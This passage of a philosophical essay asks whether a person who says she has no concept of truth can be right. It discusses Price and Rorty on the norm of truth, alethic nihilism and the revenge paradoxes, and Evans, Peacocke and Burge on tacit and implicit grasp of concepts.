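Rorty sent Price comments on the argument, and the two published an exchange in 2010. Knowles points out that the exchange contains two quite different replies.

The earlier reply is that people argue when they need to act together and not otherwise. In Knowles's example, they will keep arguing if the disagreement affects whether a country sends weapons to an ally. They don't argue about ice cream, but Rorty adds that they would if the manufacturers decided to make only one flavour. On this view, people argue because they need to cooperate, and there is no third norm. Price answers that the need to cooperate doesn't determine when people argue. Philosophers argue for years over questions that affect no joint project, and people also disagree about whether a given opinion matters for cooperation.

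The example of the demolished bridge supports Price. Rorty could reply that we argue about old bridges out of habit, because we learned to argue about bridges that people still use, and he may well be right. But a settled habit of treating disagreement as a sign of error, whether or not anything depends on it, is very close to what Price means by the third norm, so Rorty would be conceding most of Price's point.

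In a later reply, Rorty argues that the Mo'ans are impossible. He sees no reason why an interpreter would take a creature's noises for assertions if the creature never tried to correct others or get them to make the same noises. He also argues that nobody can justify a claim by her own standards unless she knows what it is to justify one by other people's standards. He thinks a group of people who merely announced their opinions could exist, but only as an enclave in a culture where most people engage with what others say.

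Price took this as support. He had already said that the Mo'ans might not be a realistic possibility. If taking away the third norm leaves nothing we can recognise as conversation, then the norm matters even more than he had claimed. He wrote this answer around 2008, after Rorty's death, so Rorty never replied.

Michael Bacon and David Macarthur defend Rorty by arguing that he never thought of justification as a private matter between a speaker and her evidence. Speakers justify their claims to a community, and the community can revise its standards. Suppose everyone in Ilse's village inspects bridges by looking only at the beams. By the village's standards, Tomas's remark about the pier is irrelevant and Ilse's claim is fully justified. Price thinks we can still make sense of Tomas's challenge to the standard itself, and that doing so requires a norm beyond justification. Macarthur answers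 that even a speaker who meets her community's standards is under pressure to change her view in light of better information and methods of inquiry.

Macarthur's appeal to better methods isn't enough to eliminate the concept of truth, because someone can ask what those methods are better at. If a method is better because it finds the unsafe bridges, the villagers are already judging methods by whether the resulting opinions are correct. Rorty could say instead that a better method is one that later and larger audiences will prefer, but the villagers presumably want to know whether the bridge is safe, and care about those preferences only as a guide to that.

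Knowles has two further doubts about this defence. It leaves no-fault disagreements unexplained, and it relies on a point Rorty conceded to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg in 2000, that our language can get the world right and that this involves more than the world's causal effects on us. Knowles isn't sure Rorty should have conceded this. Mara couldn't use the point, because a speaker who tries to get the world right seems to have much the same concept that Mara says she lacks.

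Peirce's followers can also treat truth as something inquirers hope to reach. Price argued that Peirce's account of truth can't supply the norm we need. Atkin, in *Intellectual hope as convenient friction*, replies that this criticism fails if we understand Peircean truth as an assumption that guides inquiry. Atkin's reply might change our view of what the third norm is, but it wouldn't help Mara either, because someone who inquires hoping to reach the truth has some idea of what she is hoping for.

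### Price's return to the exchange

In 2026 Price repeated that Rorty's objection had backfired, and described his own approach better by borrowing Bernard Williams's term "imaginary genealogy". Williams used it for a story about how creatures without a certain concept might have come to need it. Edward Craig had told such a story about the concept of knowledge. Such a story doesn't have to be accurate history, because its purpose is to show what the concept does for the people who have it. The Mo'ans can serve this purpose even if no such people could exist.

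Williams didn't want a genealogy of truth, because he thought the concept is the same at all times and in all places. Price finds this odd for a genealogist to say, since our ancestors before language had no such concept. (Asay, who expects to find it in many animals, would disagree.) Davidson described two creatures that usually react alike to the same thing but sometimes differ. He said that this difference makes the idea of a mistake possible, but that we probably can't say how creatures come to have the idea. Price thinks we can say how it starts. The creatures begin to praise those who agree with them and criticise those who don't. Social animals already have praise and blame, so they only have to find a new use for them.

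Price admits that he must say what disagreement is at this early stage. He can't say that it is thinking that the other creature has said something false, because that would assume the concept he wants to explain. He suggests that Davidson's two creatures provide part of the answer, since they can react differently to the same thing before either has any idea of falsehood.

If Price is right, we should pay less attention to how Mara describes her standards and more to what she does when someone disagrees with her. If she takes a colleague's contrary opinion as a sign that one of them is mistaken, she is following the third norm, even if she would never describe it that way.

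A person might also have the norm and then lose it by thinking about where it came from. Knowles, building on an objection by Paul Showler, supposes that we all learn Price's explanation that we criticise those who disagree with us because this pushes us to settle our differences and make progress together. Knowles thinks this knowledge would weaken our commitment to the practice. We would start to ask whether a particular disagreement was worth settling, which is close to what Rorty said we do anyway. A person who had lost the norm this way might well say "I go by what works". Price could answer that the norm also helps us track how things are in our surroundings. Knowles thinks this would force Price to separate talk that answers to the real world from talk that doesn't, a division Price has always tried to avoid.

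The explanation may not have this effect. Someone who learns why people evolved to like sugar doesn't stop liking it. Price describes the sense of common purpose in argument as automatic and unconscious, and if he is right, reading a theory of it probably won't end it.

### Whether the Mo'ans assert or believe anything

By the end of the exchange, Price was willing to agree with Rorty that the Mo'ans wouldn't make assertions or even express opinions "in the full-blown sense". If so, the Mo'ans can't show that a person could assert things without the concept of truth.

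The Mo'ans could still learn from what others say. If Tomas the Mo'an knows that Ilse is careful with engineering reports, he can learn about the bridge from her saying "the bridge is safe", much as he can learn about the weather from a barometer. Elsewhere in the same essay, Price distinguishes two things that people call representation. A barometer represents air pressure because its reading changes with the pressure. A word or thought can also represent something because of its place in a network of other words or thoughts, for example because of what follows from it. Ilse's opinion seems to represent in both ways. It depends on what engineers find, and together with her opinion about the weight of her van, it leads her to conclude that she can drive across. Unlike our opinions, it doesn't count against what Tomas thinks if he disagrees. The Mo'ans don't assert anything if asserting means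 being open to challenge from anyone who disagrees, but they do if it only means voicing an opinion that other people can use.

Belief raises a harder problem for anyone who wants to use the Mo'ans to defend Mara. Price says only that they have behavioural dispositions that we would describe as beliefs. Suppose Ilse sees the damaged pier and changes her opinion. If she can also think "the bridge wasn't safe, although I thought it was", she has already grasped the contrast that Davidson identified with the concept of truth, and she lacks only the habit of criticising people for being wrong. If she can't think this, and one opinion simply replaces another, she may lack the concept, but then she is much less like Mara, who went back to the owner to correct herself.

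So a community can lack the third norm and still have the concept of truth, unless Price is right that the norm is the most important part of the concept. Mara's defender needs an example of speakers who reflect on their past opinions as she does but lack the concept, and it isn't clear that the Mo'ans are such speakers.

### Enclaves without the third norm

Rorty's remark about enclaves leaves open that ordinary speakers might talk this way in smaller pockets, even if a whole community of Mo'ans is impossible. The American philosopher Michael Lynch describes something like this in *Truth and the Facebookians* (2023), on a Cardiff University blog. When the imaginary Facebookians talk about politics, their one rule is to say only what their friends like and what they are willing to defend against their enemies. The only fault in a political claim that affects what they do is that their own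 side doesn't approve of it.

Most Facebookians don't know this about themselves. They call their political judgments true and insist that they care about evidence and facts, though truth plays no part in what they do. Mara is the reverse, because she denies having the concept of truth although it seems to play a part in everything she does. If the Facebookians are possible, a speaker can use the word "true" constantly and sincerely without caring whether her claims are true, and her sincerity is no evidence that she cares.

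Lynch doubts that the Facebookians make political assertions at all. Their claims may amount to little more than clicking "like", which can't be true or false. He also thinks their disagreements are shallow. When one side commits itself to p and the other to not-p, both are correct by the standard they really follow, as long as their friends applaud. They may not even have political beliefs, if beliefs should respond to evidence, as the Mo'ans' opinions do. A Facebookian also can't tell a powerful majority on her own side that it is wrong, because by that standard whatever the majority approves of is correct.

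But the example doesn't describe people who lack the concept of truth. Lynch describes only how the Facebookians talk about politics. They could still check whether the last bus has gone, and anyone who does that can tell a popular answer from a correct one. They have stopped applying that distinction to politics, and Lynch worries that we may have done so too.

Mara could be an enclave of one, treating every claim as the Mo'ans do, and nothing she did that afternoon rules this out. Rorty argues that nobody can justify claims by her own standards without knowing how to justify them by other people's. This doesn't rule it out either, because Mara grew up among people who corrected one another and works with them now. But to live among people who observe the third norm, she has to understand them. When the owner says "you told me we had paid, and that was wrong", she knows he isn't asking whether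 her evidence was good at the time. If she understands his complaint, it is hard to see how she could lack the concept he is using, even if she never makes such a complaint herself. She could then truthfully say, at most, that she has the concept and gets by without using it.

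## The view that deniers reject a theory or a property and keep the concept

Mara may have used the concept of truth all afternoon while rejecting the property of truth or a theory of it, such as the theory that a true belief copies reality. Her sentence at lunch would then express a reasonable opinion badly. The English philosopher Bernard Williams accused several well-known thinkers of denying truth. One of them, Rorty, complained that Williams never said what a person has to deny to be guilty of this.

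### Williams and the deniers of truth

Williams wrote *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) against people he called "deniers". The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, describes them as people who deny that truth is a useful, coherent or politically defensible concept. Williams thought that even they must accept some "plain truths", such as that it is Tuesday or that Paris is in France. He also thought that belief by its nature aims at the truth, so people can't decide to believe something they know is false. For example, Mara can't make herself believe that the firm delivered fourteen chairs, however useful the money for the other two would be.

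Williams supported this with a story about a small society without writing, whose members warn one another about dangers such as approaching bears. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the argument in three steps. People need to cooperate, so they need to trust each other. Trust requires truthfulness, which for Williams means taking care to find out how things are and saying what one believes. And truthfulness presupposes that there are some truths.

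The reviewer doubts the claim that truthfulness presupposes truths. Suppose that whenever someone shouts that a bear is coming, they have really seen an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is false, but the person who gives it is sincere, has taken reasonable care, and keeps everyone safe. This is a good objection to the idea that careful and honest people must arrive at truths. It is less useful to someone who wants to do without the concept of truth, because the reviewer has to tell us that there was no bear, and the villagers would say the same if they caught the enemy and pulled off the suit. If Mara heard the story and said that the warning was wrong although it worked, she couldn't mean by "wrong" only that it didn't work.

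McGinn points out that Williams is a denier about ethics. Williams thought that scientists can hope to find out how things are but that nobody can hope to establish the truth in ethics. Yet people can be careful or careless in forming moral opinions, and honest or dishonest in expressing them. If Williams can describe this care and honesty without mentioning moral truth, Rorty will ask why he can't describe all care and honesty without mentioning truth. McGinn thinks Williams needed to answer this and didn't, though McGinn himself believes that moral statements can be true in the same sense as scientific ones. Whoever is right, nobody would conclude from Williams's opinions about ethics that he lacked the concept of truth, because he needed the concept to state those opinions.

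In his 2002 review of the book in the London Review of Books, Rorty objects that Williams doesn't list any propositions a person must deny to be a denier. Rejecting the correspondence theory of truth can't be enough, because Williams agrees with Nietzsche that we have no standpoint from which to compare our whole picture of the world with the world as it is in itself. But Williams does name some deniers, including Bruno Latour, Sandra Harding and Rorty, whom he puts among the "moderate" ones.

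In the review, Rorty denies that people who seek the truth have to answer to anything beyond other people, and he doubts that truthfulness has a value apart from the good it does. But he agrees with Williams that much of what is best in the modern West depends on keeping truth-seeking apart from wish-fulfilment, and he writes that we have no reason to doubt that the West is best at acquiring truth. If pressed, he would probably explain "acquiring truth" in terms of justification. He still relies on the difference between what happened and what we would like to have happened, and wants to get rid of only a philosophical picture of that difference.

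Piet could respond to Rorty's complaint by asking Mara about one claim at a time. Did the firm deliver twelve chairs? Would it still have delivered twelve if everyone in the office had gone on believing it was fourteen? Can anyone be absolutely certain of that? Is her belief a copy of something in the world? If Mara says yes to the questions about the chairs, no to the one about certainty, and shrugs at the one about copies, she accepts at least one plain truth and has rejected, or never held, some theories about truth.

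### The argument that nothing is true

Alethic nihilists go much further than Rorty, because they think that nothing is true, including Williams's plain truths. You might expect such people to have lost their grip on the concept. But the argument for nihilism depends on taking the ordinary rules for "true" very seriously. Gamester starts from two of them, in which any declarative sentence can replace p:

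- **T-In:** from p, infer that "p" is true.
- **T-Out:** from the claim that "p" is true, infer p.

Now let L be the sentence "L is not true". The rules lead to a contradiction in a few steps:

1. Suppose that L is true.
2. L is the sentence "L is not true", so "L is not true" is true.
3. By T-Out, L is not true. This contradicts the supposition, so we have to give the supposition up and conclude that L is not true.
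4. By T-In, "L is not true" is true.
5. That sentence is L, so L is true after all.

A similar problem arises without the word "not". Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose that C is true. By T-Out, if C is true then 0 = 1, so 0 = 1. We have now proved that if C is true then 0 = 1, which is just what C says. By T-In, C is true, and it follows that 0 = 1. Gamester's argument for nihilism uses these paradoxes to support its second premise:

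1. A property is truth only if it makes every instance of T-In and T-Out valid.
2. No property makes every instance of T-In and T-Out valid.
3. So no property is truth.
4. If no property is truth, then nothing is true.
5. So nothing is true.

The first premise comes from our ordinary understanding of "true". If Piet said that the firm had delivered twelve chairs but that the sentence "the firm delivered twelve chairs" wasn't true, we would wonder what he meant by "true". The second premise is plausible because if a property validated every instance, we could prove that 0 = 1. The fourth is only the claim that nothing can have a property that doesn't exist.

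Some philosophers reject the first premise and restrict the rules. Sandgren, in *Swyneshed Revisited*, takes up the work of the fourteenth-century logician Roger Swyneshed, treats liar sentences as simply false, and limits the step from p to "p is true". Gamester objects that such a restriction looks ad hoc without a principled reason for the rule to fail for exactly the sentences that cause trouble. Other philosophers reject the second premise and change the logic, and some of them accept that a sentence can be both true and false. Gamester claims only that none of these approaches has won general agreement, not that they are hopeless.

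The nihilist has a simpler answer, since she rejects every instance of T-In. She holds that L isn't true, because nothing is, but she doesn't infer that "L is not true" is true, so she never reaches the contradiction.

In daily life, a nihilist about truth would be hard to tell from anyone else, because she can believe that the firm delivered twelve chairs and send the invoice. She denies only the further claim that the sentence "the firm delivered twelve chairs" is true. She doesn't think the sentence is false either, because a sentence is false only if its negation is true. She doesn't refute herself by believing that nothing is true, because she doesn't believe that the sentence "nothing is true" is true.

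### How someone can deny that anything is true and have the concept

If T-In is part of what we mean by "true", a person who rejects every instance of it may seem to be talking about something other than truth. Gamester notes that Asay raises this objection against nihilism. Gamester answers it with an imaginary god adapted from the philosopher JC Beall. A cult worships Aiehtela (*aletheia*, the Greek word for truth, spelled backwards). By definition, Aiehtela accepts a sentence "p" if and only if p. An unbeliever considers the sentence "Aiehtela does not accept this sentence", derives a contradiction as we did with L, and concludes that there is no such god.

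A worshipper might tell the unbeliever that she doesn't understand who Aiehtela is, since Aiehtela by definition accepts "snow is white" if snow is white. But the unbeliever understands this perfectly well. She agrees that if Aiehtela exists, then Aiehtela accepts "snow is white" if and only if snow is white. She just doesn't think that Aiehtela exists. The nihilist can likewise accept every instance of this schema:

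If there is such a property as truth, then "p" is true if and only if p.

On this view, someone who denies that anything is true still agrees with everyone else about what truth would be. Similarly, anyone who follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number has to understand what a largest prime would be, and still understands it after accepting the proof. In ethics, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) explains that J. L. Mackie took claims like "it is right to help those in distress" to be about objective moral properties, but argued that there are no such properties. He could argue this and still understand the word "right".

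Asay's argument from equivalence is a harder problem for the nihilist. If the thought that the firm delivered twelve chairs is the same as the thought that this is true, then she both accepts and denies the same thought. Gamester thinks the equivalence can't be that strong, because "'snow is white' is true" entails that something is true and "snow is white" doesn't. Asay would probably insist that the thoughts are still the same. But this dispute is about whether the nihilist is consistent, and on Asay's view she has the concept of truth either way, simply because she has thoughts.

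David Liggins, another defender of nihilism, says that nihilists have the concept and also analyses it. In *Truth Without Truths* (2024), he gives an analysis in the style of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s. On a simple analysis of this type, a proposition is true if and only if, for some p, it is the proposition that p, and p. Here p takes the place of a whole sentence, not a name. Liggins doesn't take "for some p" to mean that there is an object of a certain kind, or that there is a sentence we could put in place of p. This lets him explain what it would be for something to be true without using the word "true".

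It isn't obvious how to combine the simple version with nihilism. If snow is white, and the proposition that snow is white exists, then that proposition is true. A nihilist who accepts this version must deny that there is any such proposition, which is a further bold claim. But the analysis doesn't entail nihilism. Künne, in *The Modest, or Quantificational, Account of Truth*, also explains the concept of truth by letting "for some p" range over sentence positions, and he holds that truth is a stable property of propositions. So philosophers can explain the concept in much the same way and still disagree about whether anything falls under it.

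### Pretending that some things are true

Gamester thinks a nihilist may still use the word "true", as long as she treats truth as a useful fiction. He argues that people need only act as if T-In and T-Out were valid to express agreement with everything on a blackboard by calling it true. In a society that believed in Aiehtela, people could express agreement by saying "Aiehtela accepts that", and a secret unbeliever could join in. The practice would still work even if everyone were a secret unbeliever. A nihilist who calls a sentence true is therefore not sincere in what she literally says, though she may sincerely agree with the sentence.

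According to Gamester, Liggins explains how truth-talk can be useful when nothing is true, but he doesn't recommend that nihilists pretend. Liggins's nihilist accepts a statement of the form "'p' is true if and only if p" only when she denies p. If she believes the firm delivered twelve chairs, she accepts the right side but denies the left, so she must deny the whole statement. Gamester thinks such a nihilist could explain other people's use of "true" but couldn't use it herself. She might replace it with sentences using "for some p", but he finds this unrealistic for everyday conversation.

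Gamester admits that pretending is enough only if agreement and disagreement are all that truth-talk is for. Suppose Bran wants a beer, believes there is one in the fridge, goes there and finds it. We naturally say that he succeeded because his belief was true. A deflationist can say instead that Bran believed there was a beer in the fridge, and there was. The nihilist can give explanations like this too, but they leave something out if truth itself helps to explain Bran's success. Gamester isn't a deflationist, so he concludes only that deflationists ought to be nihilists.

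Bradley Armour-Garb and James Woodbridge (2016), in *Alethic fictionalism, alethic nihilism, and the Liar Paradox*, defend the idea that ordinary talk of truth already involves pretence. Liggins had objected that a view of this type, proposed by Beall, makes us wrong about our own minds, because we think we believe, and don't merely pretend, that many things are true. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge reply that the pretence is part of how the words get their meaning, and that speakers needn't be pretending anything or know about it. They add that people may well be wrong about their own mental states anyway. If they are right, people's opinions about what they do with "wrong" and "right", including Mara's, are poor evidence of how those words work.

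### The revenge objection

Armour-Garb and Woodbridge also argue that nihilists can't escape the paradoxes so easily. A "revenge" problem is a new paradox built from the notions used to solve the old one. Against Liggins, they construct a sentence which says that nobody is entitled to affirm what it says. If you were entitled to affirm it, it would be right, and then you wouldn't be entitled. So you aren't entitled to affirm it. But you have now established what the sentence says, so it seems that you are entitled to affirm it after all. This reasoning doesn't use the word "true", so saying that nothing is true doesn't help.

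Against Gamester, Armour-Garb and Woodbridge (2023), in *Revenge for Alethic Nihilism*, use the following sentence, where "acceptable" means that one should accept it:

(R) If R is acceptable, then R is true.

Suppose the nihilist finds the first half of R, "R is acceptable", unacceptable. By the classical logic Gamester relies on, a conditional is acceptable if its first half is unacceptable. So R is acceptable, and she should accept that it is, which contradicts what we supposed. She therefore has to accept both R and its first half. But she can't accept the second half, "R is true", and a conditional with an acceptable first half and an unacceptable second half is unacceptable, so she also has to reject R. People who aren't nihilists avoid this problem because they can say that R is true.

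Armour-Garb and Woodbridge consider several replies Gamester might give, including that the nihilist can accept the second half of R as part of her pretence. They answer with a stronger sentence, which says that if the sentence itself is acceptable, then the claim that it is true is *seriously* acceptable. Accepting that claim as part of a pretence is not accepting it seriously.

Gamester could also point to the sentence "If this sentence is acceptable, then 1 = 0". It causes the same trouble for everyone, whether or not they think anything is true, so everyone needs a solution, and the nihilist may be able to borrow it. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge doubt that she could. They suggest, without endorsing the idea, that someone who believes in truths might be able to call the sentence true but unacceptable. That would be odd, since a person who calls a sentence true normally accepts it. So the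 reply about 1 = 0 seems reasonable, though it still leaves the nihilist without a solution. Liggins evidently thinks that objections of this sort fail, since a section of *Truth Without Truths* (2024) is headed "Nihilism's Immunity From Revenge".

The revenge objection may show that the nihilist's view is wrong or even inconsistent, but it doesn't count against her mastery of the concept. She clearly understands what she is denying. To get into this difficulty, she had to know which inferences people make with "true", derive the contradiction from them, and choose a step to reject, which few people who readily call things true could do.

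### When Mara means exactly what she says

Gamester's nihilist says that nothing is true, while Mara said that she has no concept of truth. Nobody can believe that nothing is true without having the concept of truth, so if Mara believes this, her own sentence is literally false. To read her charitably, we have to take "I have no concept of truth" to mean something like "I don't believe in truth" or "I have no use for it". People do talk this way, as when a dairy farmer who knows what a day off is says he has no concept of one.

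Rejecting a theory doesn't make Mara's sentence true either. Even if she takes truth to be final certainty, her word "truth" may still mean truth, just as the sofa theorist's word still meant sofas. If it does, a listener who discovers her theory has found a sensible reason for a false statement.

Piet can test the charitable reading by offering it to her. He might ask whether she means that nobody is ever certain, that "true" doesn't stand for a real feature of anything, or that she doesn't care about truth as long as the bills get paid. If she says yes to one of these, he has probably understood her, and they can argue about that claim instead. Her agreement isn't proof, since people sometimes accept a neat paraphrase out of politeness, but it is better evidence than his own guess.

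She may also consider all of these readings and reject them. Suppose she tells Piet that she has no opinion about certainty, that she isn't claiming that nothing is true, and that she means her statement the way someone would who said she had no concept of zugzwang. The charitable reading then fails. If Piet still insists that she must mean one of the things she rejected, he is no longer interpreting her. He would also be treating every such statement as a slip of the tongue, so he could never believe anyone who told him they lacked a concept. He has to take her sentence literally and decide whether a person who goes back to the owner to withdraw a mistaken report could be right that she lacks the concept.

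## What it takes to have a concept one does not acknowledge

To decide whether Mara is right about herself, Piet needs to know what having a concept requires. On Asay's account, being able to think that the firm delivered twelve chairs is enough. Other philosophers require more, but usually not that a person recognise the concept as her own. Badici and Ludwig (2007), in *The Concept of Truth and the Semantics of the Truth Predicate*, take having a concept to be a kind of competence. On their view, a person has a concept if she can apply it correctly in her reasoning and in response to what she believes and experiences, even if she has no word for it.

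If that is right, Mara can have a concept without believing that she has it. But people with different abilities can behave in the same way, so we also need to know which ability explains her behavior.

### What people know but can't say

The philosopher Martin Davies distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what a person can put into words, such as the sales tax rate, which Mara can tell you. Implicit knowledge guides what a person does even though they can't state it. Mara might see at a glance that a delivery note is forged but be unable to say how she can tell.

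Tacit knowledge, in the linguistic sense, is further from anything she could say. The word "she" can refer to Mara in "Mara thinks that she is tired" but not in "She thinks that Mara is tired". Fluent speakers of English hear this difference without effort. Linguists explain it by a rule about the positions of pronouns and names in the structure of a sentence, and they attribute tacit knowledge of the rule to people who have never heard of it.

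Mara has the concepts she would need to describe the forged note, such as the concepts of ink and a signature, and she may find the words if she looks at it for longer. But nobody supposes that a child who understands pronouns has the linguist's concepts of sentence structure. So if Mara's knowledge of truth is like her knowledge of forgeries, she probably has the concept of truth, and if it is like her knowledge of grammar, she may not. (Philosophers don't all use the terms this way. When Peacocke speaks of tacit knowledge, he means knowledge that a person can have only if she has the concept in question.)

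### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans invented a tiny language to show how we could find out what a speaker tacitly knows. Wright (1986) describes and criticises the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. The language has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Suppose "a" stands for John, "b" stands for Harry, "F" means bald and "G" means happy. Then "Fa" means John is bald and "Gb" means Harry is happy.

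Suppose two people, Otto and Rosa, speak this language. Otto has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Rosa knows what the names and predicates mean and how to combine them. We need 100 axioms to write down what Otto knows, one for each sentence, but only 21 for what Rosa knows: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining them, by which a sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to the person named. Otto and Rosa understand the same sentences and give each one the same meaning, so we can't tell them apart by asking what any sentence means.

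Evans suggests that we look at the causes of their understanding. Rosa has twenty states, one for each name and each predicate, and each state helps to explain how she understands ten sentences. Otto has a hundred separate states. Rosa could come to understand all 100 sentences after hearing only ten, if each contained a new name and a new predicate and she could tell which part of the meaning belonged to which word. Otto would still have ninety to learn. If Rosa forgets what "a" stands for, she loses ten sentences at once, and if she also forgets "F", she loses nineteen in all. Otto can forget any one sentence and still understand the rest.

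The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a problem Davies found with the evidence from forgetting. Suppose Otto's brain stores his hundred sentences in a ten-by-ten grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and the other along its column. If the supply to the top row fails, Otto forgets every sentence about John at once, just as Rosa would, even though he never had any separate knowledge of the name "a".

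Davies therefore adds a test of how speakers change their minds. If Rosa learns that "a" stands for John's brother, she makes one correction and understands all ten sentences differently, whereas Otto has to correct them one by one. The blog post raises the question of why nobody could invent a trick like the nutrients for this test too. Perhaps someone could, using a grid that copies each correction along its row. But if Otto's memory did this reliably and got all ten sentences right, it would be hard to say what he still lacked.

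Wright's main objection is that such evidence doesn't establish that a speaker's brain state has anything to do with what a word stands for. Suppose scientists find a single state in Rosa's brain that is active whenever she understands a sentence containing "a". We could report this by listing the meanings of the hundred sentences and adding that ten of them have a common cause. Wright also points out that Evans finds only twenty states in Rosa for the 21 axioms. No state corresponds to the rule for combining words, because Evans defines knowing a name or a predicate in a way that already includes combining it correctly. But without that rule, the other twenty axioms don't yield the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans hasn't explained how the axioms relate to the speaker.

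### One ability or several habits

Mara can't have memorised every instance of the equivalence schema, the way Otto memorised his language, because there are infinitely many. But she could have memorised a few phrases and when to use them. She might say "that's right" when someone says what she would say herself, "that's wrong" when someone says what she would deny, and "I take that back" when she would no longer say what she said before. These habits could be independent of one another. Or they could all come from one general ability to move from any statement to "that's right" and back.

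We could try to find out whether she has one general ability or separate habits by watching how she learns a new word. Suppose she takes a job in the Netherlands and hears her colleagues say "klopt" ("that's right") whenever someone reads out a correct total. If she has one general ability, she could soon use the word about the weather or last year's deliveries, and withdraw a claim of her own by saying "klopt niet", whereas with separate habits she would have to learn each of these uses from scratch. Forgetting would be weaker evidence, because if an illness took away "that's right" and left "I take that back", she might have lost only a phrase.

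We would learn more from how she changes her mind. Suppose Mara uses a page of figures for an invoice, reports them to the owner and agrees with Piet about them, then discovers that they come from the wrong year. If she has one ability, she should see that the invoice, the report and her agreement with Piet all need correcting. If she has only separate habits, she might correct the invoice and leave the other two as they are. Her actions on the afternoon of the twelve chairs don't help here, because the invoice and the payment to the supplier were unrelated.

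Wright's objection would still apply even if we had strong evidence for a single ability, because that ability might be to compare what people say with what the speaker thinks now. If she says "that's right" whenever she agrees with a statement, she will nearly always say it when she takes the statement to be true, because people take their beliefs to be true. Saying it when she agrees and saying it when the statement is true are different rules, but they give different results only when she considers that something she believes now may be wrong, as she does when the columns don't add up and she can't find the bad entry.

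Badici and Ludwig give another reason to doubt that understanding truth takes only competence with the schema. Suppose we add two words to a language, "true₁" and "true₂", and give each its own copy of the schema. If the schema fully determined what they mean, they would mean the same thing. Let A be the sentence "A is not true₁" and B the sentence "B is not true₂". Each leads to a contradiction, just as the liar sentence L did. But "A is not true₂" doesn't lead to one, and even seems to be the right thing to say about A. Since it matters which word we use, the two can't have the same meaning, so the schema doesn't determine what they mean.

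Paradoxes seldom arise in a joiner's ledgers, so a speaker could use the schema alone for most purposes. More important for Mara's case, Badici and Ludwig argue that the English word "true" fails to express the concept of truth, because no word can express it for the language it belongs to. They think we still have the concept and can think coherently about truth. If they are right, we can learn even less from Mara's avoidance of "true" than it seemed, since people who use the word constantly don't express the concept with it either.

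### Newton, Leibniz and the idea of a limit

Peacocke argues that a person can follow a definition nobody has yet written down. One of his examples is the calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed in the seventeenth century. To find how steep the curve y = x² is at some point, we can measure its slope over a small step h:

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

If we then drop the h, we get 2x, the correct answer. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley asked what sort of number h was supposed to be, since it must be nonzero for us to divide by it but zero for us to drop it. Newton and Leibniz had no clear answer, though their methods gave correct results.

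In the nineteenth century the mathematician Karl Weierstrass solved this problem with a definition that never requires treating h as zero. The slope is 2x because 2x is the *limit* of 2x + h as h approaches zero. This means that for every positive number ε, however small, there is a positive number δ such that 2x + h differs from 2x by less than ε whenever h is between −δ and δ and isn't zero. Here we can let δ equal ε.

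Peacocke thinks that Newton and Leibniz already had the concept of a limit. They had what he calls an implicit conception of it, meaning that they grasped roughly the condition Weierstrass later wrote down, without stating it. He thinks this explains why they got so many cases right, and also how someone can read a new definition and see that it fits what she meant all along. Mara might have an implicit conception of truth too. She would then be using the concept without being able to explain it, and might recognise the equivalence schema if Piet showed it to her.

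In his later work, Peacocke holds that to have any concept is to know tacitly the rule that determines what the concept refers to. In a review of Peacocke's book *Truly Understood*, Witmer (2009) points out that this view gives up Peacocke's earlier hope of saying what it takes to have a concept without presupposing that the person has it. The tacit knowledge Peacocke now describes includes the concept it is meant to account for. It is trivially true that a person has the concept of a limit, for example, if she knows something she could know only by having that concept.

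Peacocke replies that such an account still has consequences we can check, because we can use our own grasp of the concept to work out what someone with the implicit conception would think or do. Witmer accepts this but thinks Peacocke is no longer explaining what makes it the case that someone has a concept. Peacocke's reply is useful to Piet, who can work out what to look for from what he would say himself about a wrong invoice. But if Mara does what he expects, a critic who doubts that she has the concept of truth will also doubt that she has tacit knowledge involving it.

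Another difficulty is that Newton's results fit more than one definition. We could also measure the slope by taking a step of size h in both directions:

((x + h)² − (x − h)²) / 2h = 2x

The two-sided definition agrees with Weierstrass's for smooth curves. They disagree for the V-shaped curve y = |x|, which has no slope at its lowest point on Weierstrass's definition but a slope of zero there on the two-sided one. We can't tell from Newton's work on smooth curves which of these he had in mind, and perhaps he had neither. Mara's corrections may likewise fit both the concept of truth and some concept of what everyone would accept after checking the books.

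*The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* (1998), a reply to Peacocke, suggests that a person's implicit conception is just the pattern of inferences she makes in practice. If so, Piet wouldn't have to guess at a hidden definition in Mara's mind. He would still have to decide which inferences count, and how many of them she could refuse to make before she no longer had the concept.

### Having a concept and getting it wrong

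Tyler Burge, who invented the sofa theorist, also described a man who has had arthritis in his wrists for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The man gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge thinks the man had a false belief about arthritis, the same disease the doctor has in mind. If the man had been using his own concept, one that covered thigh pain, his belief might have been true, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. So he has the concept of arthritis even though he understands it incompletely.

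Part of the reason is that the man accepts correction from people who know more. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, starts from a broadly Fregean view on which explaining what distinguishes one concept from another requires considering knowledge and the norms of good thinking. Someone who holds such a view could say that the medical standard for "arthritis" applied to the man's belief before he knew what it was.

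Mara is nearly his opposite. He misapplies the word "arthritis" and trusts the experts, while she applies "wrong" as everyone else does but wouldn't change her opinion about herself because a philosopher told her to. If she has the concept of truth, it must be because of how well she uses it rather than because she defers to experts.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that competent speakers can reject even a sentence that seems as trivial as "Every vixen is a vixen". He imagines two such speakers. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes that foxes don't exist and that there is a conspiracy to make people think they do, so he concludes that the sentence is false. Stephen has a theory of vagueness. He thinks that some animals are borderline cases of a vixen, and that "if it is a vixen, it is a vixen" is neither true nor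 false of such an animal. He therefore doesn't accept the sentence.

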